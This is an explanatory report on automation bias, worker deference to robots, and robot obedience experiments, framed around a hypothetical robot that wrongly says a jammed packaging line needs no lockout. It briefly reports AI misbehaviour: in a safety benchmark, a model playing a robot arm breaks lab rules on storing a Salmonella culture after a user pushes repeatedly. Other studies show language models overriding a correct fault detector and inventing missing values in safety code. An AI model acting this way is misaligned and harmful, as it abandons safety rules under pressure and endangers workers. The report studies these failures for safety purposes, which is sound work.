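# Do workers challenge unsafe instructions from their employer's robots?

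## What happens when a robot tells a worker how to handle a hazard?

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, lift, pack and carry in factories and warehouses. For most of their history they have worked apart from people and given them no instructions. Manufacturers now sell robots that work within arm's reach of staff, and language models, the software behind chatbots, let a robot hold a conversation in ordinary words. A robot on the shop floor could therefore tell an employee what to do next, including how to deal with equipment that can crush a hand. If the instruction is unsafe, the employee has to notice and then decide whether to object. A robot's deployer is the person or organisation that a user holds responsible for it. In a factory the deployer is usually the employer, who also decides which workers get shifts.

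### Robots at work in 2026

The most common factory robot is still an arm that repeats a programmed movement inside a cage, which people normally enter only when the arm has stopped. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot designed to share a workspace with people, usually without a cage. Mobile robots carry goods around a warehouse or between workstations. Humanoids have two arms and a roughly human build, and some developers pair them with language models so that people can talk to them.

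IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the industry's international federation, reports a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. The total does not separate caged arms from cobots. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, a market overview and a weaker source, puts cobots at close to 12% of the industrial robots installed in 2024, up from about 10.5% in 2023. If that is roughly right, about seven in eight robots installed that year were conventional.

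Humanoids are far rarer. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports estimates by the market researcher IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, but that only about 30% went into real-world work. Most of the rest went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions. The humanoids in real-world work move things. Agility Robotics' Digit has carried more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia, and Figure AI's Figure 02 spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Each deployment covers one task in one controlled area.

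Mobile robots are harder to classify. Some warehouse models have a screen that shows a picker which item to take from the shelf. This is an instruction, but about goods rather than hazards. Shipment figures don't show how many cobots or mobile robots give instructions to the people working beside them.

Research on talking robots has not concentrated on robots that give orders either. Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024), in *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics*, sort the field by who communicates with whom: people give robots tasks, robots inform people, robots talk to each other, and a single robot uses language internally to plan. They judge language models best suited to the first use. In their scheme, a robot that addresses a person mostly explains or justifies its own behaviour. But they also argue that a shared language lets robots and humans take each other's place at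 any level of a team, which would include the level that assigns work.

Forecasts differ on how soon humanoid robots will work next to staff. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and warns that the safety standards are nowhere near ready. Gartner analysts, cited by Sellers, expect fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. A robot that tells a factory worker how to handle a hazard is therefore plausible in the near term, but the deployments on record do not yet include one.

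### A jam on the packaging line

In a hypothetical case, a food plant's packaging line folds, fills and seals cartons. It is well behind target with an hour of the shift left when a carton crumples and gets stuck between the sealing jaws, behind a guard. A robot the employer bought stands beside the line, giving spoken instructions and showing each step on a screen. It tells the operator to open the guard and pull the carton out, and says lockout isn't needed.

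Lockout/tagout means isolating a machine from its energy sources, and locking and labelling the isolation point, before anyone reaches in. eCFR's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2020), the US federal regulation, sets the order of work. The employee first identifies the types and amount of energy in the machine, then shuts it down, operates every device that cuts it off from its energy, and fixes a lock or tag to each device. The employer's procedure must also include a test that the isolation has worked. Pressing the stop button does not isolate the machine, because the button acts only on the control circuit and leaves the power connected.

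The precaution exists because a jammed line can look switched off while it is still energised. Compressed air may be holding a jaw half closed, or the conveyor may restart when the crumpled carton is removed and no longer blocks a sensor. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued the rule, it forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths and 60,300 injuries a year (OSHA, 1989). The danger persists. In its guide for manufacturers, the CDC, the US public-health agency, lists attempts to clear a jam without de-energising the machine among the common causes of lockout injuries.

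Such a hazard can remain after it injures someone, as a recent case at a New Jersey bakery shows. gHale (2026), in *Safety Fines for NJ Pastry Maker*, reports that a worker broke an arm in January 2026 while cleaning a conveyor belt that nobody had locked out. In April, a second worker, from a staffing agency, got an arm stuck while cleaning the same belt as it moved. OSHA learned of the January injury while investigating the April one. It proposed $351,120 in penalties, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Bakery and Staffing Agency Face Fines After Injuries* (2026).

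It is harder to establish how often workers skip lockout. Inspectors recorded 1,863 violations of the standard in fiscal 2026, the third-highest total for any rule, according to preliminary figures in Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards* (2026). But Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) reports that missing paperwork, not missing locks, drives more than 70% of lockout violations, so citations are a poor measure of how many people reach into live machines. The example includes a missed target because production pressure can undermine lockout even in workplaces that comply with the rule, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Lockout/Tagout Violations Persist Despite Clear OSHA Standards* (2026) argues.

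Some jams need no lockout. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* guidance describes an exception for minor servicing during normal production, which applies when the task is routine, repetitive and integral to that production, and the employer protects the worker effectively by some other means, such as a special tool or a local disconnect that only that worker controls. In a letter of interpretation, OSHA (2003) gave clearing paper jams as a task that the exception may cover. The packaging-line jam falls outside it because the operator has to reach past a guard into the sealing jaws, this is not a routine part of running the line, and nothing else keeps the jaws from closing. An operator could therefore lose an arm by following an instruction from the robot that would be correct at another machine, and one who has often heard it when it was correct has less reason to stop and think.

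The robot might give the wrong instruction because it applied the exception to the wrong machine, or because it yielded to a person. In one episode of *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models stay safe when they control robots, a model plays a robot arm at a laboratory bench. The model has the laboratory's procedures, which prohibit keeping biological cultures in the reagent fridge. When a user asked it to put a *Salmonella* culture there, the model refused. It refused again when the user pushed back, but gave in when the user pushed a second time. A single text-based episode can't establish how often this happens, but it suggests how a supervisor who wants the line moving could, by insisting, get a robot that had the rule right to pass on a bad instruction.

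### What the operator can do

We assume that the operator has the training and authority to lock out the machine, as the standard requires. An operator without them would have to fetch someone, which would take more time. The operator can respond in four ways.

The operator can comply by opening the guard and reaching in without saying anything. Compliance means carrying out an instruction, whatever the worker privately thinks of it.

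The operator can also comply under protest, saying that this looks wrong but reaching in anyway. The protest may help the next person if somebody hears it, but it doesn't protect the operator, whose arm is already between the jaws.

In a workaround, the worker does the job another way and tells nobody that they didn't follow the instruction. Here the operator might lock the machine out anyway, clear the carton and carry on. That is safe for today, but it leaves the robot's advice uncorrected for the night shift, and the robot's log will show a cleared jam, just as it would if the operator had obeyed. Other workarounds feel safe but aren't, such as hitting the stop button before reaching in.

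A challenge means openly questioning, refusing or halting the instruction because it seems unsafe. Unlike an operator who complies under protest, one who challenges an instruction keeps their hands out of the machine until the doubt is settled. Challenge overlaps with safety voice, the research term for speaking up about a hazard to someone who can act on it. An objection made to a robot fits that definition only if the robot can change the plan or pass the objection on to someone who can act.

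An operator will challenge a robot's instruction only if several conditions are met in turn. First, the operator must notice the danger. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and neglect evidence against it, makes this harder. The operator must then judge the danger worth raising, which is less likely when the last ten jams were cleared without trouble. The operator must also expect to be safe in raising it. A legal right to refuse, which protects workers who decline dangerous work under stated conditions, may help here if the operator knows about it and trusts it. Finally, the operator needs a way to stop, either a switch within reach or stop-work authority, a company policy that lets any worker halt a task they believe is unsafe.

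Some invented numbers show how these steps combine. Suppose that 100 operators receive the robot's instruction, that half of them notice the danger, and that 60% of those who notice speak up. Then

P(challenge) = P(notice) × P(speak up, given noticing) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

and 30 of the 100 challenge. The 60% has the later steps folded into it. It could arise, for instance, if 80% of the 50 who notice think the matter worth raising (40 people), 75% of those 40 expect to be safe in raising it (30 people), and all 30 have a way to stop. If a third of those 30 had no way to stop, the total would fall to 20.

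Because the steps multiply, improving one can only raise the number of challenges as far as the others allow. With these numbers, a plant that persuaded everyone who notices the danger to speak up would still get only 50 challenges out of 100, and a plant with perfect hazard training would get 60. The 60% speak-up rate has to be measured among people who noticed the danger. Experienced operators may be both quicker to see it and readier to object, in which case a rate taken from the whole workforce would give the wrong answer.

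### Trust and fear look alike

A challenge rate of 30% could also come from a plant where everybody sees the danger but only 30% dare to say so, or from one where only 30% see it and all of them speak up. Camera footage of the line would look the same in both plants, with 70 out of 100 operators reaching into the machine.

Deference means doing what a robot or person says instead of acting on one's own judgement, and it may come from trust, habit or fear. An operator who defers from trust thinks the robot's reading of the machine's state is probably more accurate than a person's could be. If the robot is less reliable than that, the operator is overtrusting it. An operator who defers from fear knows that the jaws are live, but also that the robot records stoppages and a manager reads the record. Evidence that the robot makes mistakes should change what the trusting operator does. The fearful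 operator already knows about the mistakes, and a credible promise that nobody will suffer for stopping the line might help more.

An operator may follow a robot's instruction because they trust the robot or because they are afraid to contradict it. To tell these motives apart, a researcher would have to ask operators in confidence what they believed about the robot, or separately vary the robot's reliability and the employer's access to its log and see which changes their behaviour. This is harder than usual when the employer owns the robot. Operators may trust it because the company chose it and presumably checked it, and they may be afraid to contradict it for the same reason.

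### The missing experiment

In a direct test, an employer's own robot would give workers an instruction that appears to endanger them at a machine, with the real danger secretly removed. Researchers would count how many workers comply silently, comply under protest, work around the instruction or challenge it. Searches of robotics and computing preprints found no such experiment, but they did not cover the occupational-health literature or companies' own trials, so one may exist. The test would be awkward to run because the employer would have to let researchers deceive its staff about a hazard, and the staff would need to be sure afterwards that their responses could not be held against them.

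The closest studies each lack a hazard or an employer's power over participants. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, a 2025 experiment on conformity to robots, is unusual because its participants had a tie to the institution running it. It recruited 17 Ghent University students and researchers from the building where it took place. They described pictures and did other tasks at a screen, with no dangerous machinery involved. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) proposes using robots closer to those in a factory. Industrial-type robot arms would act as the group in a repeat of Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment, in which people hear a group give a plainly wrong answer before giving their own. The plan covers influences such as peer pressure, stress and the robots' credibility, but not an employer's power.

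In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a short or tall robot carrying a tablet asked participants to fill in a 300-question survey. The participants had finished a computer task, had been told that the experiment was over, and were waiting for their credits. The researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. They define compliance as doing what someone asks while having the option to refuse. These participants could refuse with little or no consequence, which may not be true for an operator on a production line that is behind schedule.

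Deference that comes from trust is easier to study in a laboratory. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) had people search for hidden cubes with a robot and then solve a series of puzzles, waiting each time for the robot's recommended answer before giving their own. The researcher had told them that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. Any deference in this setting owes little to fear of an employer, so the design helps isolate trust but doesn't shed light on other reasons for deferring. *When Robots Say No* (2025) studied the reverse situation, in which a person gives a robot an unsafe command. Its 54 participants, mostly young and most of them in Ukraine, read short scenes and rated the robot for obeying or refusing.

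Laboratory results of this kind could overstate or understate how often employees would follow a robot's unsafe instructions. Volunteers have no wages at stake, so they may refuse more readily than employees would. But they may also follow instructions that an experienced operator would reject, because they can assume that a university will not let them come to harm and they have no lockout training to check the instructions against.

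## Can workers tell that a robot's instruction is unsafe?

Workers have to notice that a robot is wrong before they can challenge it. Most research on how often people catch a machine's mistakes has studied pilots, doctors and people running simulated plants. Researchers distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation.

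The robot on the packaging line could cause an error of commission or omission. If it says that lockout isn't needed and the operator reaches in, that is a commission error. If it lists the steps for removing the carton but doesn't mention the compressed air behind the jaw, and the operator therefore assumes it is safe to proceed, that is an omission error. Training that reduces one type of error may not reduce the other.

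### When a diagnostic aid gets it wrong

The closest industrial evidence comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where researchers put engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself until something fails, such as a valve that leaks or sticks. An alarm comes on, and an automated aid names the fault and lists what to do. Before ordering a repair, the student can check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The student also has to divide their attention between this work and two side tasks.

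In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) divided 56 students into four groups of 14. The first group worked without an automated aid. For the second, the aid only gave a diagnosis. For the third, it also listed actions for the student to carry out, and for the fourth, it carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed them. All the students had learned the system in a 4.5-hour session and passed a test on its faults. The researchers warned the aided groups that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

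The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, raising students' accuracy to nearly 100%, compared with about 91% for students without it. It got the next fault wrong, and 18 of the 42 aided students ordered the repair it proposed. Only 57% of the aided students identified that fault correctly, compared with 93% (13 of 14) of the unaided students.

The students given a list of actions to carry out were in much the same position as an operator given steps by a robot, and half of them followed the wrong diagnosis. In the other two aided groups, 43% and 36% did, but the groups were so small that the differences could easily be due to chance.

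Of the 18 students who went wrong, 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down when they reached the contradictory readings, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

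They tested this in a second experiment, with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it, and six of those had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other five had made every check, but four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which the aid's diagnosis implied, when the reading had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

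An operator might therefore look at the pressure gauge, as the procedure requires, and still reach into a live machine. A supervisor watching would see that the operator had checked the gauge. The students also had no employer to fear, and almost all of those who deferred did so without noticing anything wrong. Protection for workers who speak up would not have helped those students, because they saw no problem to report.

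### What it takes to make people check

The aid gave half of the students in the second experiment a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between. Students who had seen an early failure gradually came to trust the aid again, but they kept checking it more thoroughly than the others. The session lasted about two hours, so it is hard to know whether the effect would last through a year of correct instructions.

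The lesson also seems to be narrow. In a 2008 experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students on the same kind of simulation. They warned all the students that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid again missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed a second fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, which suggests that experiencing one missed alarm taught the first group more than the warning had.

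Then the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Students who had already seen the alarm fail to sound were no less likely to follow it than the rest. They had learned that the alarm could fail, but they still believed the diagnoses. If this carries over to the factory, an operator who has seen the robot overlook a jam will watch the line more closely but may be no quicker to doubt the robot's advice about lockout.

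*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The later experiment's results are somewhat more encouraging, as an early failure cut commission errors by more than three quarters but didn't eliminate them. The kind of training may explain the difference. After a verbal warning, 18 of 42 students followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 after a failure of the right type, though these figures come from separate experiments.

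This is a problem for employers who hope to make workers safer by buying a more accurate robot. Suppose that a robot gives 100 wrong instructions a year, and that its operators, who know its mistakes well, follow 4.5% of them. Somebody would then reach into a live machine four or five times a year. Now suppose that a better model gives only ten wrong instructions a year, but that its operators have never seen it make a mistake and follow 20.4% of them. There would be about two incidents a year, so cutting the robot's mistakes by 90% would only cut incidents by about half. At the 43% rate from the first experiment, there would be about four incidents, nearly as many as with the old robot. The real rates in a factory could be very different, but a more reliable robot may not make its operators safer to the same degree.

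### Following steps by hand

Experiments on step-by-step physical instructions are closer than on-screen fault diagnosis to an operator's task of pulling a carton out of a machine, but few of them include a deliberate error. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) shows one way to do this. In one condition, 28 people searched for an object using cues in an augmented-reality headset, which overlays text and images on the wearer's view. On 17% of trials, the cue marked an object that closely resembled the target, a mistake that a machine-learning system might make. The researchers had told participants not to rely fully on the cues. A factory experiment could give workers an instruction that is correct for the neighboring machine but wrong for theirs.

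In *From Following to Understanding*, Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025) watched how people followed instructions that were all correct. Sixteen participants made coffee and assembled an electronic circuit while a headset displayed the steps. They rated their trust in the system at 4.94 out of 5 for the coffee and 4.5 for the circuit, and 13 said that clear instructions led them to carry out steps automatically. One participant zeroed the scale as directed without realising that it was there to measure the water. Another began the circuit with questions about how the parts connected, then forgot them once the steps were going smoothly.

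The second participant's experience is more worrying for safety, because a doubt that could have grown into an objection disappeared when nothing interrupted the work. Zhang and colleagues added short questions to the steps, asking people to challenge an assumption, connect an action to its outcome or imagine a different situation. These questions raised scores on a later quiz about the task and led people to seek more information. A robot could likewise ask what the jaws will do when the carton comes free. No one has tested whether such a question would help people catch a false instruction, and a robot that is wrong about the hazard may not ask the right question.

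### Does expertise protect people?

Students and first-time coffee makers have little experience to fall back on, but researchers have also tested medical professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Sánchez (2026) reviews the experiment and other work on AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?*

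Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The drop in accuracy is the difference between cases with right and wrong suggestions, rather than between reading with and without the software, so part of it may come from the help that right suggestions gave. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Sánchez counts simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal for further research, not as proof of an effect in clinics.

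Experts did better in another imaging study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. With only nine readers, the study is too small to overturn the mammogram result. The AI's error was also a false alarm, whereas the robot on the packaging line says there is no danger when there is.

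There are good reasons to expect an operator to do better than a radiologist. A radiologist has to judge faint patterns from the image alone. The operator can see the open guard and the jaws, and may hear air escaping. The operator can also apply the lockout rule regardless of the robot's reading of the machine's state. Finally, the operator's own arm is at risk, which should make them pay closer attention, whereas no participant in these experiments faced any danger.

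But people don't always use the evidence available to them. The students' readings unambiguously contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots often followed it even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that its advice didn't fit.

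A hazard can also be invisible, as when a jammed line looks switched off but isn't. To make sure the machine is off, the operator has to isolate it and test the isolation, which takes more effort than looking. In the first Berlin experiment, students made 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system. The drop was small, but it was largest in the group whose aid did the most work for them, and the students were not under pressure to meet a production target.

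### Learning the job from the machine

To catch a robot's mistake, the operator has to know something the robot didn't tell them, which is a problem if the robot also taught them the job. The Weizenbaum Institute's *The ironies of automation* (2021) argues that as machines become more complex, people need a deeper understanding to deal with failures but get fewer chances to acquire it. Manufacturers sell digital assistance systems partly on the promise that people without prior knowledge can operate equipment by following steps on a screen. A worker who learns that way may know every step of clearing a jam without knowing which one keeps the machine's jaws from closing.

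*Learning via assistance systems in industrial manufacturing* (Wotschack, Vladova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether some background knowledge helps. In a factory laboratory at the University of Potsdam, 59 students followed an assistance system's instructions for operating machines to produce artificial knee joints. Before they started, 35 of them received a ten-minute introduction to the whole process and how its tasks fit together.

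The results give the idea only weak support. Students who received the introduction completed 8.82 pieces on average, against 8.33 for the others, and made slightly more errors (0.25 against 0.22 on the researchers' scale). The paper's abstract reports gains in both productivity and quality, but the averages don't support that claim. Students who received the introduction did better than the others among those who produced the most pieces, but worse among those who produced the fewest. However, the researchers grouped students by output, which the introduction was supposed to change, so the comparison can't establish who benefits from it.

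The experiment also contained no false instruction, and we can infer little from higher output about whether people would notice one. Wotschack and colleagues cite a more suggestive result from Mark and colleagues (2020), who compared a digital assistance system with paper instructions. The people using the digital system were faster at first, but those using paper overtook them because they adapted how they worked after a few cycles, while the digital group kept to the given steps. Departing from the steps to work faster isn't the same as recognising a dangerous one, but both require workers to think about what a step is for.

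The case for teaching workers why each step exists therefore rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Ten minutes of training on how a factory's tasks fit together may do little for safety. The case is still strong for lockout, because an operator who has never learned that the stop button leaves the power connected has no basis for disputing a robot that says the machine is off.

### How often would the robot be wrong?

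The more errors robots make, the more workers need to catch them. Language models differ widely in how well they answer questions about industrial hazards. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about workplace hazards and accidents, many of which required combining evidence from several images. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 88.7% correctly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, answered 70.7% correctly overall, but only 53.6% of the questions that asked it to identify a hazard. In a separate run, Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 61% of the questions on machinery and guarding.

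A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 37.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After extra training on safety questions with worked reasoning, it reached 89.0%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A manufacturer might well choose a small model so the robot can run it without a network connection, and a buyer couldn't easily tell whether it had the extra training. These models date from mid-2026, and later ones may do better. Even so, picking the right answer from a list is easier than telling a person what to do at a machine whose condition is uncertain.

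A robot on a production line would probably not rely on a language model alone, since the line has sensors and perhaps its own fault detector. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) examined what happens when a language model makes the final decision after seeing such a detector's result. Seven recent models diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant, first from the process data alone and then with a simple statistical model's diagnosis as well. They were right 64.67% of the time with the data alone and 77.43% with the added diagnosis, but the statistical model by itself was right 83.33% of the time.

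Adding the language model thus made the diagnosis worse, mostly because the model ignored the detector when the detector was right. In 295 cases a language model was wrong at first and the detector was right, and in 140 of them the model's final answer was still wrong. It gave up a correct answer for the detector's wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. A robot might therefore tell an operator that the jaws have no power when a sensor a metre away has the correct reading. Showing that reading next to the advice on the robot's screen would let the operator compare the two, although the Berlin students showed that a contradictory number on a screen can achieve little.

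How workers ask for help may matter too. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had language models write small programs for construction-safety calculations, such as whether a trench needs a protective shield. The requests imitated a safety manager who cited regulations and supplied the figures, a foreman who was rushed and informal, and a worker who was informal and left out essential facts. The models invented missing values in 64.7% of the programs for the manager, 82% for the foreman and 87.3% for the worker. Of the programs that ran without crashing, 45.3% contained errors in their safety logic that the user would have had no obvious way to see.

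These numbers probably overstate the risk from a current robot. Uddin used small, older models, and another language model wrote the requests. The instructions also told the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing, so they were partly doing what Uddin had asked. The study can't separate the effect of a hurried tone from that of missing information, because the worker's requests had both. Missing information is the more likely cause and would be a problem on any shop floor. An operator who calls out that the carton is stuck won't mention which air valve is open, and a poorly designed robot would assume the answer instead of asking or checking.

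### Who would catch it on the packaging line?

A novice who learned the line from the robot is the least likely to catch the error. The Berlin students could diagnose most faults on their own before they used the aid, and many still followed it when it was wrong. A novice has no diagnosis of their own to check against the robot's. If the robot has always said that this kind of jam needs no lockout, the novice will think that is normal and have no reason to be alarmed by another instruction that sounds correct. The novice's best chance is a rule they can remember without understanding the machine, such as never reaching past an open guard without their own lock on the isolation point.

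Temporary staff are a more mixed group. Some will have learned lockout thoroughly at another plant and may be more surprised by the robot's advice than the regular crew would be. But they don't know this machine, and the robot appears to. Because some minor jams do qualify for an exception, a newcomer can't easily dispute the robot when it says that this one doesn't need lockout.

Experienced workers are the most likely to know that air can hold a jaw half closed, and the imaging studies suggest that experience gives some protection. How much is uncertain, since it failed to protect the mammogram readers more than half the time. The kind of experience may also matter. A worker who has caught the robot giving bad lockout advice is better prepared than one who has followed its advice on 500 jams without harm and so has practised agreeing with it. Employers could provide this experience by having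 the robot give a false lockout instruction during training, on a machine with its power safely isolated.

Veterans may also make the mistake themselves before they ask the robot. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, 35 students matched rotated shapes, saw an automated aid's answer and could then change their own. They did worst when their first answer was wrong and the aid agreed with it. The task was not dangerous and the students were not experts in it. But if a veteran glances at the line, decides it is dead and hears the robot agree, they have even less reason to look again than a novice who is unsure.

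## Do people obey a robot in charge as readily as a human in charge?

An operator who sees that the jaws are live may still give in if the robot insists. Obedience experiments measure how people respond to this pressure. When a participant wants to stop, an authority figure tells them to continue, and the researchers record how far they go. Since 2013, several groups have run these experiments with a robot as the authority.

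### How an obedience experiment works

The American psychologist Stanley Milgram devised the procedure in the early 1960s. He told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning and memory. An experimenter in a grey lab coat had each volunteer play the teacher and give a learner an electric shock for every mistake. FORRT's teaching resource *Obedience to Authority* describes a shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. The learner knew the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the 450-volt switch, according to the British Psychological Society.

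When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used a prod, a scripted phrase urging them to continue. Milgram wrote four, each firmer than the last. The first three were requests or suggestions and generally worked, but the fourth was a plain order and always led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, suggest that a polite request from an authority can sound like a command, while an order to continue broke the promise that volunteers could leave at any time. If the same holds for machines, a robot that asks politely may get more compliance than one that gives orders.

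Researchers can no longer run Milgram's full procedure and have to stop at the tenth switch, 150 volts, and look after participants' mental state afterwards, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. Most experiments with robots replace the shocks with a tedious task and test whether verbal prods keep participants working once they want to quit. This is easier to defend ethically and more like ordinary work, but participants no longer have to choose between obeying and protecting someone from harm.

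### Renaming files for a robot

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports the first of the tedious-task experiments, run at the University of Manitoba. Participants changed file names from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to provide data for a machine-learning system. Half had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The rest had as their experimenter a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice. The researchers said the robot had advanced artificial intelligence, but a person in the next room was controlling it, as IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes.

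The researchers told participants three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they felt they had given enough data. When someone tried to leave, the experimenter asked them to continue because the study needed more data. If the participant insisted, the prods became firmer, and the session ended if they still refused after the fourth. If they went back to work, the experimenter started again with the first prod the next time they tried to quit.

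Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86% of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes with the human experimenter, compared with 46% with the robot. Those percentages would fit 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13. With groups that small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 percentage points. The robot probably had less authority than the human, but the experiment can't establish how much less.

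Participants argued with the robot, reasoned with it and proposed compromises. Many pointed out that they had permission to leave, but carried on. Some said afterwards that the robot might have been broken, though they had kept doing what it asked. A worker on the packaging line who behaved the same way would object to the robot's instruction but still follow it.

The group then tried other machines. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, report that about half of participants continued with a robot in charge after saying they wanted to stop (46% with the small humanoid, 38% with a disc-shaped robot and 50% with a machine resembling a computer server). The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether it seemed to act on its own. The groups were too small to rule one out, but these results give little reason to think that a robot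 needs a face to put pressure on people, and a talking box beside a packaging line might do so as well.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file-renaming experiment in Poland with Pepper, another humanoid robot. The robot or a human experimenter urged participants on whenever they showed reluctance, such as pausing for more than ten seconds. 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human.

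Whether a 12-point gap means much depends on how many people took part, and the university's own account, SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*, doesn't give the group sizes. With n people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly

1.96 × √((0.75 × 0.25 + 0.63 × 0.37) / n)

With 40 people per group, the margin of error is 20 percentage points, so the true difference could be anything from an 8-point lead for the robot to a 32-point lead for the human. Each group would need at least 113 people to bring the margin below 12 points.

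People also worked more slowly for the robot. They renamed 224 files on average, 37% fewer than the 355 renamed for the human. The average time per file was 82 seconds instead of 23, but a few people who almost stopped working probably raised that average, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. The number of files is therefore the safer measure. Working slowly may be a mild way of resisting a robot without defying it, but it doesn't protect someone the robot has told to put an arm into a machine.

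### Robot coaches for civilians and cadets

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) describes a US experiment with a harder task, in which participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles among similar-looking ones. They could practise for as long as they liked before a test that did not exist. After each image, a coach told them how many targets they had found. After every 25 images, the screen showed a made-up score just above the pass mark.

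The first four times a participant asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, whatever their performance. By the fourth request, the coach conceded that the participant's performance was sufficient but insisted that more practice was absolutely essential. The fifth request ended the session. The researchers measured the time between each participant's first and fifth requests.

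The first study included 60 civilians recruited on a university campus. They practised for another 21.5 minutes on average with a human coach, 9.6 minutes with a Nao robot, and 9.8 minutes with a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped floor-cleaning robot with a camera on top. Those with the coach in the room tended to continue longer than those who saw it on live video, but the effect was weak.

The second study involved 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. Haring and colleagues expected people trained to follow a chain of command might comply more. They also added Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall, in case the other robots had seemed too small and cute to have much authority. The cadets practised for 27.6 more minutes with a human coach, 11.4 with the Roomba, 8.8 with the Nao and 7.8 with Baxter. The differences between the robots were not statistically significant, so neither size nor a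 human shape appeared to increase compliance.

Military training did not make people more obedient to robots either. Averaged across the robots, the cadets continued for slightly less time than the civilians had. With a human coach, the cadets continued for longer than the civilians, although the researchers did not test that difference. Rank may be one reason, because the cadets' human coach was in her fourth year at the academy and most participants were in their first, while the robots had no place in the hierarchy. A factory robot that passes on a supervisor's orders might have a place in the workplace hierarchy.

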